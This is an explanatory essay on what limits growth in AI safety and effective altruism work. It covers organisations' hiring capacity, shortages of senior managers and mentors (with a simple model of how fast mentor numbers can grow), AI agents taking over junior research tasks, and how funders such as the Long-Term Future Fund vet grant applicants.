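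Suppose an organisation has 20 staff and grows by 25% a year, so it can hire five people. If 30 able people apply, it turns away 25 who could have done the job. At 300 hours of senior staff time each, the five hires take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. Hiring all 30 would take 9,000 hours, roughly the working year of five senior people, and an organisation of 20 may not have that many. A donation large enough to pay the other 25 salaries would not let it hire them that year. If another 30 able people applied, the organisation would probably hire a slightly better five and reject 55 people instead of 25.

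This explains how an organisation can badly need good people and still reject most of the good people who apply. Whether the limit should be 25% or 50% depends partly on how much disruption the leaders will tolerate. Senior staff's time is not always what limits growth. Some larger organisations told MATS that internal headcount rules had stopped them growing when they clearly had room for more people.

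### Objections from readers

Readers of the 2018 post largely accepted this account of hiring but objected to 80,000 Hours' messaging. One thought the real problem was that huge dollar figures and general talk of talent gaps encouraged people to prepare for jobs they were unlikely to get. Another noticed that the standard terms were inconsistent, since a funding-constrained organisation can use more money, but organisations calling themselves talent-constrained couldn't use the talent available. This reader preferred the term "organizational capacity bottleneck".

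The person who wrote the survey question replied that they had chosen it because leaders who tried to recall what they had once expected of an employee would probably answer with what they now knew, and couldn't easily forecast how well the next search would go. Even so, the choice was "probably a mistake", because the two values differed much more than most readers realised.

A commenter who had recruited for a company outside the movement raised a more awkward objection. If hiring uses as many resources as 80,000 Hours said, then taking one of these jobs does less good than it seems, and earning to give looks better by comparison because it uses up no manager's time. The reasons for slow hiring were therefore also reasons to distrust the survey figures as career advice. 80,000 Hours replied that donations which pay for new staff require the same hiring, so the two effects should cancel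 out. The commenter doubted that organisations with limited room to grow would spend extra donations on hiring, since they could instead raise salaries, advertise or pass the money on to others.

80,000 Hours eventually agreed that someone considering such a job should use a lower figure. It estimated the reduction by assuming that a hire takes a month of senior time and that a senior month is worth five junior months. Over three years, that is 5 of 36 months, or 14% of the junior employee's value. This looks too small because it includes the time spent on hiring but not the risk of failure, which accounts for $480,000 of the $780,000 difference between the two values in the invented example. 80,000 Hours also thought that about half the hiring costs have already been incurred by the time someone has an offer. On the invented numbers, accepting the offer would then be worth $370,000, so someone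 who could instead donate $500,000 over the same period to an organisation able to use it would do more good by donating.

People also disagreed about whether to encourage more applications. Each rejected applicant loses time and may become discouraged, and one commenter asked how much better the best candidate would be if the number of applicants doubled. 80,000 Hours said it was unsure. It had seen many people get jobs they almost hadn't applied for because they assumed the competition was too strong, and it suspected organisations were still missing others like them.

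### Senior and junior jobs

One comment on the 2018 post resolved much of the confusion by dividing jobs into two rough classes. Senior jobs are for people who can lead a research group, run an organisation's operations or bring a strong record in a subject. The bar is high even for able and committed people, but organisations want everyone who clears it. These hires add little to their managers' workload because they manage others or need little training. Junior jobs have broader criteria that more people meet, but the employer expects to supervise the new employee closely. Even a senior person who gave up all other work to train juniors couldn't manage dozens of them at once.

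So an organisation can fail to fill a senior post for a year while turning away good junior applicants. Filling the senior post may let it take more of them. In the invented organisation, 25% growth gives six slots in the second year. If one of the first year's five hires is a manager who can bring in another five people a year, the number rises to eleven.

The commenter worried that a 23-year-old management consultant might hear that the movement needs good people, give up a promising career and spend an unhappy period applying for jobs without success. Organisations could prevent some of this by saying exactly which senior people they would always take and publishing how many people compete for each junior place.

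Recent job adverts fit the distinction. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had senior titles and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, and hard-to-fill jobs are probably over-represented because their adverts stay up longer.

### How large a research organisation can grow

When Benjamin Todd called for projects able to spend more than $100 million a year, Khorton (2021) replied in *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* that charities whose staff mainly work at desks rarely get that big. A charity that spent $100 million, half of it on staff at $200,000 each, would need 250 employees. GiveWell spent about $6 million in 2020, excluding the grants it passed on, while the Against Malaria Foundation spent $65 million that year on delivering bednets. On this view, a movement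 that wants to spend a lot of money well needs charities that deliver something physical, led by people who can negotiate contracts and manage supply chains.

Todd agreed that such projects deserved more attention but thought a research organisation could often achieve ten times as much per dollar, so one that spent $10 million might match a physical project with ten times the budget. Another commenter listed large research bodies, including 19 American universities that each spend over $1 billion a year on research and RTI, a research institute with a budget of nearly $1 billion. Khorton accepted that RTI and the Gates Foundation were good counterexamples.

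These examples show that desk work can expand a great deal, though it may take decades. Unlike universities, effective altruist organisations also often need staff who share a detailed and unusual view of the world, and few people have that background. A further reply was that this need should shrink as a field matures, because people can break its problems into better-defined pieces for outsiders to work on. This reply applies GiveWell's condition for buying capacity to a whole field.

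### The shortage of managers and senior operations staff

AI safety organisations that want to grow now seem to have the most trouble finding people to run things. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, cites two surveys of the field, its own and a grantmaker's. In both, the hardest jobs to fill were in senior management and operations: chief operating officers, who build an organisation's systems for hiring, pay and management; chiefs of staff, who take over part of a leader's work; directors of operations; and senior managers of people or programmes. Barnes's (2025) survey of leaders, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, also listed chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, along with Mandarin speakers and people with policy experience.

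The kind of staff an organisation needs seems to depend on its size. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, published by MATS in 2024 and based on 31 interviews, found that teams of fewer than ten mainly wanted people who could run experiments, while organisations of 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which analysed three years of adverts, found that leadership jobs most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills mattered little for these jobs.

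According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an organisation that lacks a good head of operations might be able to employ several more researchers if it hired one. The overview separates "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and staff. Organisations can usually hire from outside the field for hard ops, but for soft ops they usually want someone who already knows it. GiveWell had made much the same distinction between bookkeeping and management.

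*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (Topaz et al., 2026) reports that research adverts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other roles often get hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the core requirements. These figures are impressions from organisations in the writers' networks, and the writers had an interest in the conclusion because the post also announced a training programme for generalists.

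The shortage of operations staff isn't universal. *AI safety is maturing*, a small interview study from 2026, approached about 20 organisations and reported on eight responses. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half the jobs they filled were related to operations. But the leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring operations staff was not among its main problems, because a personal recommendation had recently solved its last one. The shortage may hardly affect organisations with good contacts but severely hamper newer ones.

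Part of the scarcity arises because employers want management experience and knowledge of AI safety in the same person, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced outsiders. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* argues that organisations should find capable managers first, check that they share the mission, and let them learn the rest on the job. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* instead blames the terms of employment, because many organisations can't offer job security, real authority or competitive pay. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with thirteen professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made.

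Employers are cautious about hiring managers because the job can depend on judgement, and a manager's past work shows less about their judgement than a researcher's papers do. A chief operating officer in this field, for example, may have to plan a budget around a guess about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Many organisations therefore promote their own junior staff.

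Whether that is wise depends on how long an outsider takes to learn the field. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing* said a competent senior professional can learn enough for most such jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to acquire. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. If the participants are right, employers could ease much of the shortage themselves by hiring more outsiders. Nobody seems to have compared how outside managers and promoted juniors perform.

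The 2018 argument came up again in February 2026, when Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why well-funded organisations working on urgent problems weren't creating more jobs. Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, answered that organisations can need more people without having the managers to absorb them. Nick then asked why they didn't put more money into middle managers, onboarding and training, noting that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic had hired fast and trained people who weren't a perfect fit.

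The reply is a strong one, because AI safety has far more money than the movement had in 2013. GiveWell answered that management is among the hardest things to buy. It had considered outsourcing management and recruitment, expected poor results, and decided to develop its own analysts into managers, which takes years. Some AI safety organisations are now trying to move faster. 80,000 Hours knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. In August, MATS advertised for a recruiting lead to build a hiring process that can fill more than 40 posts a year and double its team (*Recruiting Lead*, 2026). If these organisations manage it without their work getting worse, limiting growth to 25% a year will look more like a precaution than a necessity.

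## How mentoring limits the supply of researchers

Senior researchers in AI safety supervise the people their own organisations hire, and many also train newcomers who have no job in the field yet, so time spent on one group takes time away from the other. Courses can teach newcomers to program or to train a neural network without taking up a senior researcher's time. The argument that mentors are the bottleneck therefore depends on the parts of research that courses teach badly.

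### What a mentor adds to a course

Learners get feedback on some research skills much sooner than on others. They can see within minutes whether a program runs, but they may wait weeks to learn whether they were right to drop an experiment, and months to learn whether they picked a good research question. A student can practise coding hundreds of times in a short course, but in a year of working alone they will choose only a handful of questions. Researchers call the skills with slow feedback "research taste". Taste takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use, so an experienced researcher can improve a beginner's project a good deal in one short meeting a week.

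Suppose a newcomer wants to spend three months building a tool that detects when a language model is lying. A mentor might ask who would use the tool, then suggest trying the simplest method for a week before building anything elaborate. When a result looks exciting, the mentor will often think of a dull explanation and an experiment that could rule it out. If nothing has worked after a month, the mentor can judge whether that is usual for such projects or a reason to stop.

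A mentor also learns how well someone works, which matters because employers rely heavily on references from people they trust. Applications are a poor substitute for a mentor's judgment. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, test scores, education and reviewers' marks together account for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Each figure is based on only 55 to 67 people, all of whom had already been accepted, so the analysis provides little evidence about how well applications separate strong candidates from clearly unsuitable ones.

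Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, has supervised dozens of MATS fellows, and his plans give an idea of how much time mentoring takes. For the group starting in January 2026, he planned to take about eight fellows, who would work in pairs for 12 weeks, and to meet each pair for an hour and a half a week. That is six hours of meetings a week and 72 in total, or nine per fellow, not counting time spent on messages, reading drafts and choosing the fellows. He planned to choose the eight from about 32 candidates through a five-week online trial. To enter the trial, each candidate had to submit a research project that took about 12 hours.

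Nine hours is far less than the 300 hours of senior time that the hypothetical hire in the previous section took. But a mentor doesn't have to give fellows a job afterwards, and Nanda chooses people who can work largely alone. Mentors also differ a great deal, and counts of mentors or mentor places don't reflect this. A participant in MATS's summer 2023 programme wrote *Picking mentors for research programmes* after seeing how varied other people's experiences of supervision had been.

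### Mentoring, management and encouragement

People who complain of a lack of mentors may mean a lack of mentoring, management or encouragement. A mentor helps someone learn skills, plan a career and understand the field, even if the two never work together. A manager decides what an organisation needs to do and who should do it, and may also mentor staff. Someone a newcomer respects can encourage them by seeking them out to say that their work matters and that they should aim higher. Encouragement may take an hour, whereas mentoring and management go on for months.

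Someone in effective altruism who drew this distinction in 2021 guessed that the movement's greatest shortage was of managers, followed closely by mentors. They had also tried to find out whether encouragement made much difference, but found no clear answer. The guess was one person's impression of the whole movement, and AI safety may differ. However, it is consistent with the hiring surveys in which AI safety organisations named senior managers among the hardest people to find.

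Each kind of help removes a different limit. An extra mentor produces trained people, who may then find no job, while an extra manager lets an organisation employ more of them. Encouragement is easy to give, but if it only persuades more newcomers to apply, it adds to an already plentiful supply of applicants. Persuading an experienced researcher to start mentoring or to found an organisation would do more good.

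### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Mentors train some of the people who will later become mentors, so their number can grow roughly as a population does. A simple model shows what the growth rate depends on. Let M(t) be the number of mentors in year t:

M(t) = (1 − a) × M(t − 1) + k × p × q × M(t − d)

Here a is the share of mentors who stop each year, and k is the number of trainees each mentor takes per year. A share p of trainees stay in the field, and a share q of those who stay become mentors themselves, d years after their training. The first term counts last year's mentors who are still mentoring. The second counts new mentors, who trained under the mentors of d years ago.

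Suppose that 10% of mentors stop each year, each mentor takes four trainees, half the trainees stay, and a fifth of those become mentors after four years. Then k × p × q = 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the number of mentors grows by a constant factor g each year, the equation becomes g = 0.9 + 0.4/g³, which gives g = 1.158, or growth of about 16% a year.

| Change to the illustrative inputs | Growth per year | Years to double |
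|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 4.7 |
| Each mentor takes eight trainees instead of four | 28% | 2.8 |
| Trainees become mentors after two years instead of four | 23% | 3.4 |
| 5% of mentors stop each year instead of 10% | 19% | 4.0 |
| Twice as many people apply | 16% | 4.7 |

Doubling the share of trainees who stay, or the share of those who become mentors, has the same effect as doubling the number of trainees per mentor. Doubling the number of applicants has no effect by itself, because the mentors' places are already full. A larger pool could still help if programmes used it to choose people more likely to stay and become mentors.

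Data from MATS provide a rough check on two of the inputs. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which is 1.2 fellows per mentor, or 2.4 a year if every mentor takes part twice, so the assumption of four trainees a year looks high. But MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, so assuming that only half stay may be too pessimistic, at least for such a selective programme. With 2.4 trainees a year and 80% staying, growth is 15%, almost the same as before. If mentors take part only once a year, growth drops to 6%.

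The other inputs are harder to check. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, but founding a company is different from mentoring, so this doesn't give a value for q. Four years may be too long for the most capable people. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda in 2025, he had worked on interpretability for about four years and had already mentored about 50 people.

The model also treats its inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. If a mentor with eight trainees gave each half as much attention, and only a tenth of those who stayed became mentors instead of a fifth, growth would fall back to 16%. The model leaves out money and jobs, which both affect how many trainees stay. Perhaps its biggest omission is people who become mentors without having trained in the field, such as professors and industry researchers who move into safety mid-career. If enough of them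 arrived each year to replace the 10% who stop, growth would rise from 16% to 22%.

Fast growth also makes the average mentor less experienced. At 16% a year, nearly two-thirds of mentors would have mentored for less than four years, and at 28% about three-quarters would. Readers raised this worry in response to *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. One argued that newcomers need time to learn a field's existing knowledge before they pass it on, and that they don't get enough time if the field grows above a certain rate.

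Another reader thought the typical MATS participant had become steadily weaker over several cohorts, and said that half of participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, coding test scores and job placements had all improved. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped slightly, although the fourth had included more very incompetent people. Both sides may be right, because they were measuring different abilities. MATS could have been selecting better engineers who had thought less about the risks. That would matter for the growth of mentoring if those engineers made good staff but poor judges of which problems to work on.

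### What employers told MATS

The most direct recent evidence for a shortage of mentors comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote up the results. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs are based on fewer interviews.

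MATS concluded that technical organisations have a serious shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the guidance drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations respond by being "hyper-selective", looking for people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction, and turning away juniors who would have become useful with help. In the growth model, this selectivity lowers p, the share of trainees who stay, and so slows the growth in the number of mentors.

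Selective employers also want more evidence about each candidate, and fellowships provide it because a mentor watches the fellow work for months. Some interviewees wanted four-week trials as well, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard report on each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This seems an easy improvement because mentors have already spent the time needed to judge their fellows, but it would work only if they were willing to write frankly about weak ones.

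The interviews have clear limits. MATS describes its article as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. MATS also has a stake in the conclusions because it trains researchers, and the article gives fellowships a crucial role and ends by inviting donations. Employers can explain what stops them hiring juniors, but they don't know how well the people they rejected would have done. One reader asked whether MATS had checked the predictions in its similar 2024 report and was told that it had made no formal assessment.

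Still, the account agrees with what GiveWell said about its own hiring in 2013 and with comments from several leaders in the 2019 survey, none of whom was trying to promote a fellowship. Supervision therefore probably limits hiring in many organisations. These accounts are weaker evidence that the field as a whole lacks mentors, because a researcher with no time to manage another employee may still be able to meet a fellow once a week.

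### AI agents and junior researchers

AI systems can now do much of the work that organisations used to give beginners, such as writing code and running routine experiments. MATS's interviewees mostly expected this to reduce the need for beginners rather than the need for supervision. They said that senior engineers got far more out of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human input) because seniors could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted what the agent produced, and someone then had to rewrite it. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would want fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with judgement about research and strategy.

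Other accounts support this, though most are about software engineering in general. Christopher Rackauckas, who maintains a large collection of open-source scientific software, uses AI agents to submit tens to hundreds of changes a day, many of which succeed. Students on a summer programme use the same tools and send him what he calls spam. In *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*, Rackauckas (2026) attributes the difference to knowing the code and the subject. Wang (2026) collected accounts from junior and senior engineers and found that both groups kept control of the agent on familiar tasks with clear goals. The groups differed on unfamiliar tasks with vague, changing goals, and much research is of this kind.

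It is harder to say whether the tools save supervisors time overall. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they thought AI had raised their productivity by 50%, but some spent much more time on tasks when they used it, partly because they had to clean up code they hadn't written. One interviewee was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, and some staff reported fewer chances to mentor. Fewer questions save senior staff time in the short run, but a junior who asks a colleague may also learn that they asked the wrong question, which an AI system won't necessarily tell them.

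The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), used to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing by trying it clumsily himself or asking a student to run something quick. Now an AI agent gives him a first answer after a few days of computing, without taking up anyone else's time. The supervisor no longer has to explain a small task, but a student loses a chance to learn to recognise a promising result.

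Newcomers can also use AI to replace part of a mentor's help. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake. He recommended having a model set exercises on a paper and correct the answers, asking it what a research plan had missed, and telling it to criticise a draft harshly. He thought the models of 2025 were good at junior-level work in a subject but bad at expert-level work. So a beginner could learn faster but would still need an expert's judgement about what to work on.

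Some of the evidence on poor code is already out of date, because newer models have replaced those covered by the Anthropic survey. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's staff judged AI-written code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal to it by June 2026, and an AI reviewer now checks every proposed change. Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. Supervisors will therefore probably spend less time correcting juniors' code than they did in 2025. They may not save as much time on judging which experiments to run, and faster experiments could give them more results to judge.

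AI tools could let each mentor take more trainees and help trainees become mentors sooner, but they could also reduce the number of junior jobs. If each mentor took six trainees instead of four, but only a quarter of trainees stayed in the field instead of half, the growth rate in the model would fall from 16% to 12%. No study from 2026 seems to have measured how many hours mentors spend on each trainee with and without AI agents, and the employers' forecasts have not yet been tested.

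### Willing mentors without fellows

A rival explanation is that the field has plenty of good mentors, but nobody has introduced them to newcomers. Some researchers mentor well inside a programme but stop when they leave because they don't look for people to help. If many potential mentors are like that, a matching service would ease the shortage much faster than waiting for trainees to gain experience.

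MATS has the best evidence for this view. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied to mentor in MATS's winter 2024–25 programme. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. The surplus has since grown. Kidd reported that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Applications to mentor were growing 2.2-fold each year, compared with 1.8-fold for applications to be a fellow and 1.25-fold for the number of researchers in the field.

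These figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of people willing to mentor. They also show that the growth model is incomplete, since the number of trained mentors could hardly have more than doubled every year. Most of the increase must have come from existing researchers deciding to take part. MATS makes that easy by finding, paying and housing the fellows and giving each a research manager, so a mentor needs little more than time and a project.

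Willing mentors are not necessarily good ones, however. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy groups and funders rated the 87 applicants. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, along with some who scored between 5 and 7 and would make the research more varied. It set the cut-offs partly to admit good mentors and partly to arrive at 80 fellows. The published figures don't show how many rejected applicants were poor mentors and how many were decent ones for whom MATS had no room.

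People also disagree about what a good mentor works on. In that cohort MATS accepted a relatively small share of the interpretability researchers who applied and a larger share of those working on evaluations or on overseeing and controlling AI systems. One reader of Kidd's post complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment. Kidd answered that the complaint was about two people, and that the decision had drawn on experts in their field and feedback from past fellows. Someone who shares the reader's view of the research would think that good mentors are scarcer than one would think from MATS's figures, and that MATS had turned two of them away.

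*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer participants than they have room for, even though many also have acceptance rates below 3%. Something other than the number of mentors limits intake in the programmes with spare places. Mentors may prefer to leave a place empty rather than take a fellow they have doubts about, which would be sensible if weak fellows take up more of their time than strong ones.

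The matching objection holds for short projects with outside support, because programmes have found far more willing mentors than they can use. It is much less convincing for the long supervision a promising fellow needs to become able to lead a team, because a matching service can't turn a researcher's offer to meet two fellows for 12 weeks into an offer to employ them for two years.

### How many people one mentor can train

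Nanda's record suggests that a single mentor can train many people. Of the roughly 50 people he had mentored by 2025, seven were working at leading AI companies and several others held important government posts. *Neel Nanda*, published by MATS, later said he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows. If all of them are among the 446 fellows MATS had trained by early 2026, he had supervised about one in seven.

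He explained to 80,000 Hours that he enjoys supervising people, thinks he is good at it, and believes he can achieve much more by improving 10 or 20 other researchers than by working alone. He said many researchers supervise only grudgingly. If so, the field could get more training from the same number of senior people by assigning most fellows to the few who like supervising. MATS has moved slightly in this direction. The typical fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others the following winter.

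Large groups have a drawback, though. Nanda warned applicants that the online trial was unstructured, with only him for more than 30 participants, and that this suited some people much better than others. He can supervise so many partly because he selects people who need little help. The fellows who miss out are often those who need a mentor most. Employers with few supervisors likewise prefer candidates who hardly need supervising. His specialty may also make supervising a large group easier, since an interpretability project on a small model can give useful results within weeks. A mentor in a field where nobody agrees on what progress looks like would probably struggle to supervise eight people in six hours a week.

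Nanda also thinks people underrate junior mentors. He advises newcomers to write to someone who joined a team within the last six months, because that person has more free time and still knows a lot that a beginner doesn't. For help with methods, reading and technical questions, this would shorten the delay in the growth model from years to months. Recent arrivals are less reliable on which problems matter, and they can sound as confident as an expert when they are wrong. Employers would also give less weight to a reference from them.

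Another proposal would do without mentors. Researchers would publish open questions, funders would attach prizes to them, and anyone could compete. Nanda was doubtful because someone has to state each question precisely and check the answers. He expected an hour of his time to lead to more research if he spent it on mentoring instead. Prizes also pay only after the work is done, so a newcomer without savings couldn't afford to compete.

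### Training outside the field

Universities and companies train far more researchers than AI safety programmes do, and the field can recruit some of them. Of the 33 people in four recent groups of Nanda's fellows, 12 were doctoral students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs, and five were former software engineers. So about half had received substantial training that the field did not have to provide.

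AI safety fellowships could not provide the training for some jobs. MATS distinguishes safety research at the leading AI companies from building safety measures into commercial products. Engineers who build these measures have to make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS's interviewees said that this takes skills engineers develop over years in industry, and that companies mostly fill such jobs from their existing staff. A shortage of mentors at nonprofits has little effect on those jobs.

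A PhD gives a student several years of supervision, while a fellowship gives a few months. But a PhD is slow, and Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, joked that his most important career decision was not to waste five years on one. A supervisor outside the field can teach a student to design experiments and judge results, but may have no view on which problems need solving to reduce the risk from advanced AI. The student still needs advice on that from someone in the field, though probably for weeks rather than years. Outside training therefore means each student needs less time from the field's mentors, and it helps most with research that resembles ordinary machine learning. That kind of research now dominates the field, so the field probably depends less on its own mentors than it did in 2020.

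### Research or mentoring

Measured by the number of papers produced, mentoring is a much better use of Nanda's time than writing papers himself. His 72 hours of meetings are less than two weeks of full-time work and should lead to four papers, since his eight fellows work in pairs. He could hardly write four papers in two weeks. Mentoring would still be more productive if choosing the fellows and reading their drafts took several times as long as the meetings. By other measures, more mentoring may not be the best use of a good researcher's time, even where mentors are scarce.

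The comparison assumes that the fellows would not have produced much without him. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is useful evidence, but alumni can't easily know what they would have done otherwise, and "possibly" is a weak claim. They were also crediting the whole programme, including its money, its office and the other fellows. Some might have written a different, equally good paper elsewhere.

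Mentoring can also help the mentor's own work. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda discussed how supervising nine people at once had helped his research. It may hinder other researchers. A theorist whose ideas take months to explain could lose more from an afternoon of meetings than a newcomer would gain, and a researcher who dislikes supervising will probably do it badly.

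The answer also depends on how much time the field has. On the illustrative assumptions, someone who finishes training at the end of 2026 becomes a mentor at the end of 2030. If MATS's interviewees are right that AI will do much of the routine work of research before then, training more people to run experiments will be less useful than the interviewees would have expected a few years ago. In that case, a mentor should spend more of those weekly meetings teaching fellows to choose problems.

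## How funders vet new projects, and the 2019 claim that they could not keep up

People who can't find a job in AI safety can ask a funder to pay them to work alone or to start an organisation. The funder has to judge whether they can do the work, as an employer would, but usually without a trial period. In March 2019 Toon Alfrink argued that funders had too little time to judge most newcomers properly, and that this kept effective altruism's money from people who could have used it well.

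### From application to payment

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave an unusually full account of one grant round. The fund pools donations and spends much of the money on individuals and small projects, many of them concerned with AI. Five unpaid managers ran the fund alongside other work. They received almost 100 applications in early 2019 and recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150.

The managers and two advisers first read the applications, mostly on their own, and scored each from −5 to +5, abstaining if they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls to discuss every application that at least one person liked. Between calls, they interviewed applicants and contacted references. Oliver Habryka, who wrote 14 of the published explanations, distrusts interviews because applicants are trying their best to look competent. A reference from the economist Tyler Cowen helped one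 applicant, but Habryka gave it less weight because he didn't know how freely Cowen recommended people.

Managers also ask experts about research they can't judge alone. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, wanted money to study how to stop AI agents from having large unintended effects. Habryka admired the way Turner worked but thought the research was unlikely to solve the central problems. He recommended $30,000 because researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and said he probably wouldn't have done so otherwise.

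For less technical projects, the managers think more about the team. Habryka didn't know the people who wanted $28,000 to give copies of a novel to contestants at mathematics olympiads, and he called their competence the weakest part of the case. He supported them because they were working with two groups that had done similar things well, and because little could go wrong.

At first the managers added up everyone's scores, but some disliked how this favoured projects that everybody found vaguely good but nobody found exciting. Halfway through, they switched to a system that let each manager direct 15% of the budget largely as they wished, unless another manager vetoed the grant. The switch added one grant and removed another, so the voting rule mattered much less than the managers' opinions of the applicants. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which held the money, then checked that each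 grant was legal and practical. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout record, *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grantees and $875,150, $48,000 less than the managers had recommended.

A large funder's staff do more to shape a project before they approve it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its investigators usually find potential grantees themselves. After a first conversation, the investigator often writes a short note for senior colleagues, to avoid spending weeks on a project they would reject. A typical investigation then takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. It covers the plan, the likely difficulties and what the grantee would do with different amounts of money. The investigator's manager and senior leaders usually decide within two weeks, and they sometimes ask for a narrower project or add money for another employee. Over 99.5% of the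 grants they approve are paid, so nearly all the vetting happens before the lawyers and accountants get involved.

When the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, it estimated that the process would take grantees only 2 to 10 hours. Investigations may have become more demanding, or the newer estimate may be more realistic.

### Judging a stranger

Anyone with a lot of money to give away and little time must decide whose judgement to rely on. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) explained how Coefficient Giving, which he then helped lead, handled this. A funder's leaders can assess every project themselves, but they usually know far less about each one than their staff, who may recommend whatever is easiest to defend. Fixed criteria and panels of reviewers reduce favouritism, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, and unusual ideas do badly. Karnofsky preferred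 to find people with good judgement and defer to them.

Those people are hard to find. Like many employers, Karnofsky thought the only good way to judge someone was to work with them for a long time. He also warned that a funder who backs whoever seems most impressive will tend to support people who have already succeeded, in fields that are already popular.

He kept checking even his own staff's recommendations, though they had a track record with him that a stranger asking for $30,000 would lack. He and Cari Tuna wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of the grants each programme officer recommended. For another 40%, they wanted to see why someone who knew more might be excited. They would accept the last 10% on trust if the possible harm was manageable.

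Habryka estimated that someone the managers knew nothing about would take an extra 5 to 10 hours to assess, including interviews and references. If half of 100 applicants passed the first screening and all needed this, the managers would need another 250 to 500 hours in a round lasting about a month, which was more time than they had. The first reason Habryka gave for turning down applications was that a plan seemed good but he couldn't assess the applicant in the time available. He thought this probably explained why so many grants went to people the managers had already dealt with.

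Grantees didn't need to know a manager personally. Habryka had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about, but one of the managers had some indirect connection to most of them or had seen them show good judgement in public discussions. The managers used reputation to make up for the time they lacked for vetting. Reputation is useful evidence, but an able person whom nobody in these circles knows can't supply it.

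Some readers found this unacceptable. One said the fund shouldn't appoint managers who lacked time to assess strangers, and suggested judging proposals without considering who sent them. Habryka replied that most plans depend on the skill of whoever carries them out, and that without the extra hours he would expect the average grant to do more harm than good. Another reader proposed spending about 5% of the fund's money on administrative staff. Habryka thought a part-time assistant might be worth hiring but didn't know who would manage one.

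In June 2020, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund ran three rounds a year with about 50 applications in each. Habryka estimated that assessing half of these applicants thoroughly would take 375 to 750 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. So one more good evaluator could have cleared the backlog, but funders had to vet evaluators too, and Habryka believed that very few people had a record of good judgement in this work and were free to do it.

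### Alfrink's argument

Alfrink published *EA is vetting-constrained* on 9 March 2019 under the pseudonym "EA person", because he was associated with projects that might need money from the funders he was criticising. He revealed his name after readers praised the post. The post appeared shortly after the account of 20 failed job applications, and he offered it as an explanation of why such applicants couldn't find work.

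He thought readers accepted that effective altruism had billions of dollars and that many talented people wanted jobs in it but couldn't get them. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ those people, and he personally knew at least five of the founders. Since money, workers and organisations were all available, he thought the bottleneck was funders' limited capacity to tell which organisations were any good.

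He supported this with the experience of two start-ups. One reached the interview stage with a funder but was rejected. The funder explained that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on references. The other start-up approached at least four funders. Three of them deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not given one. At one point it wrote that "we don't currently have the capacity to review your application sufficiently".

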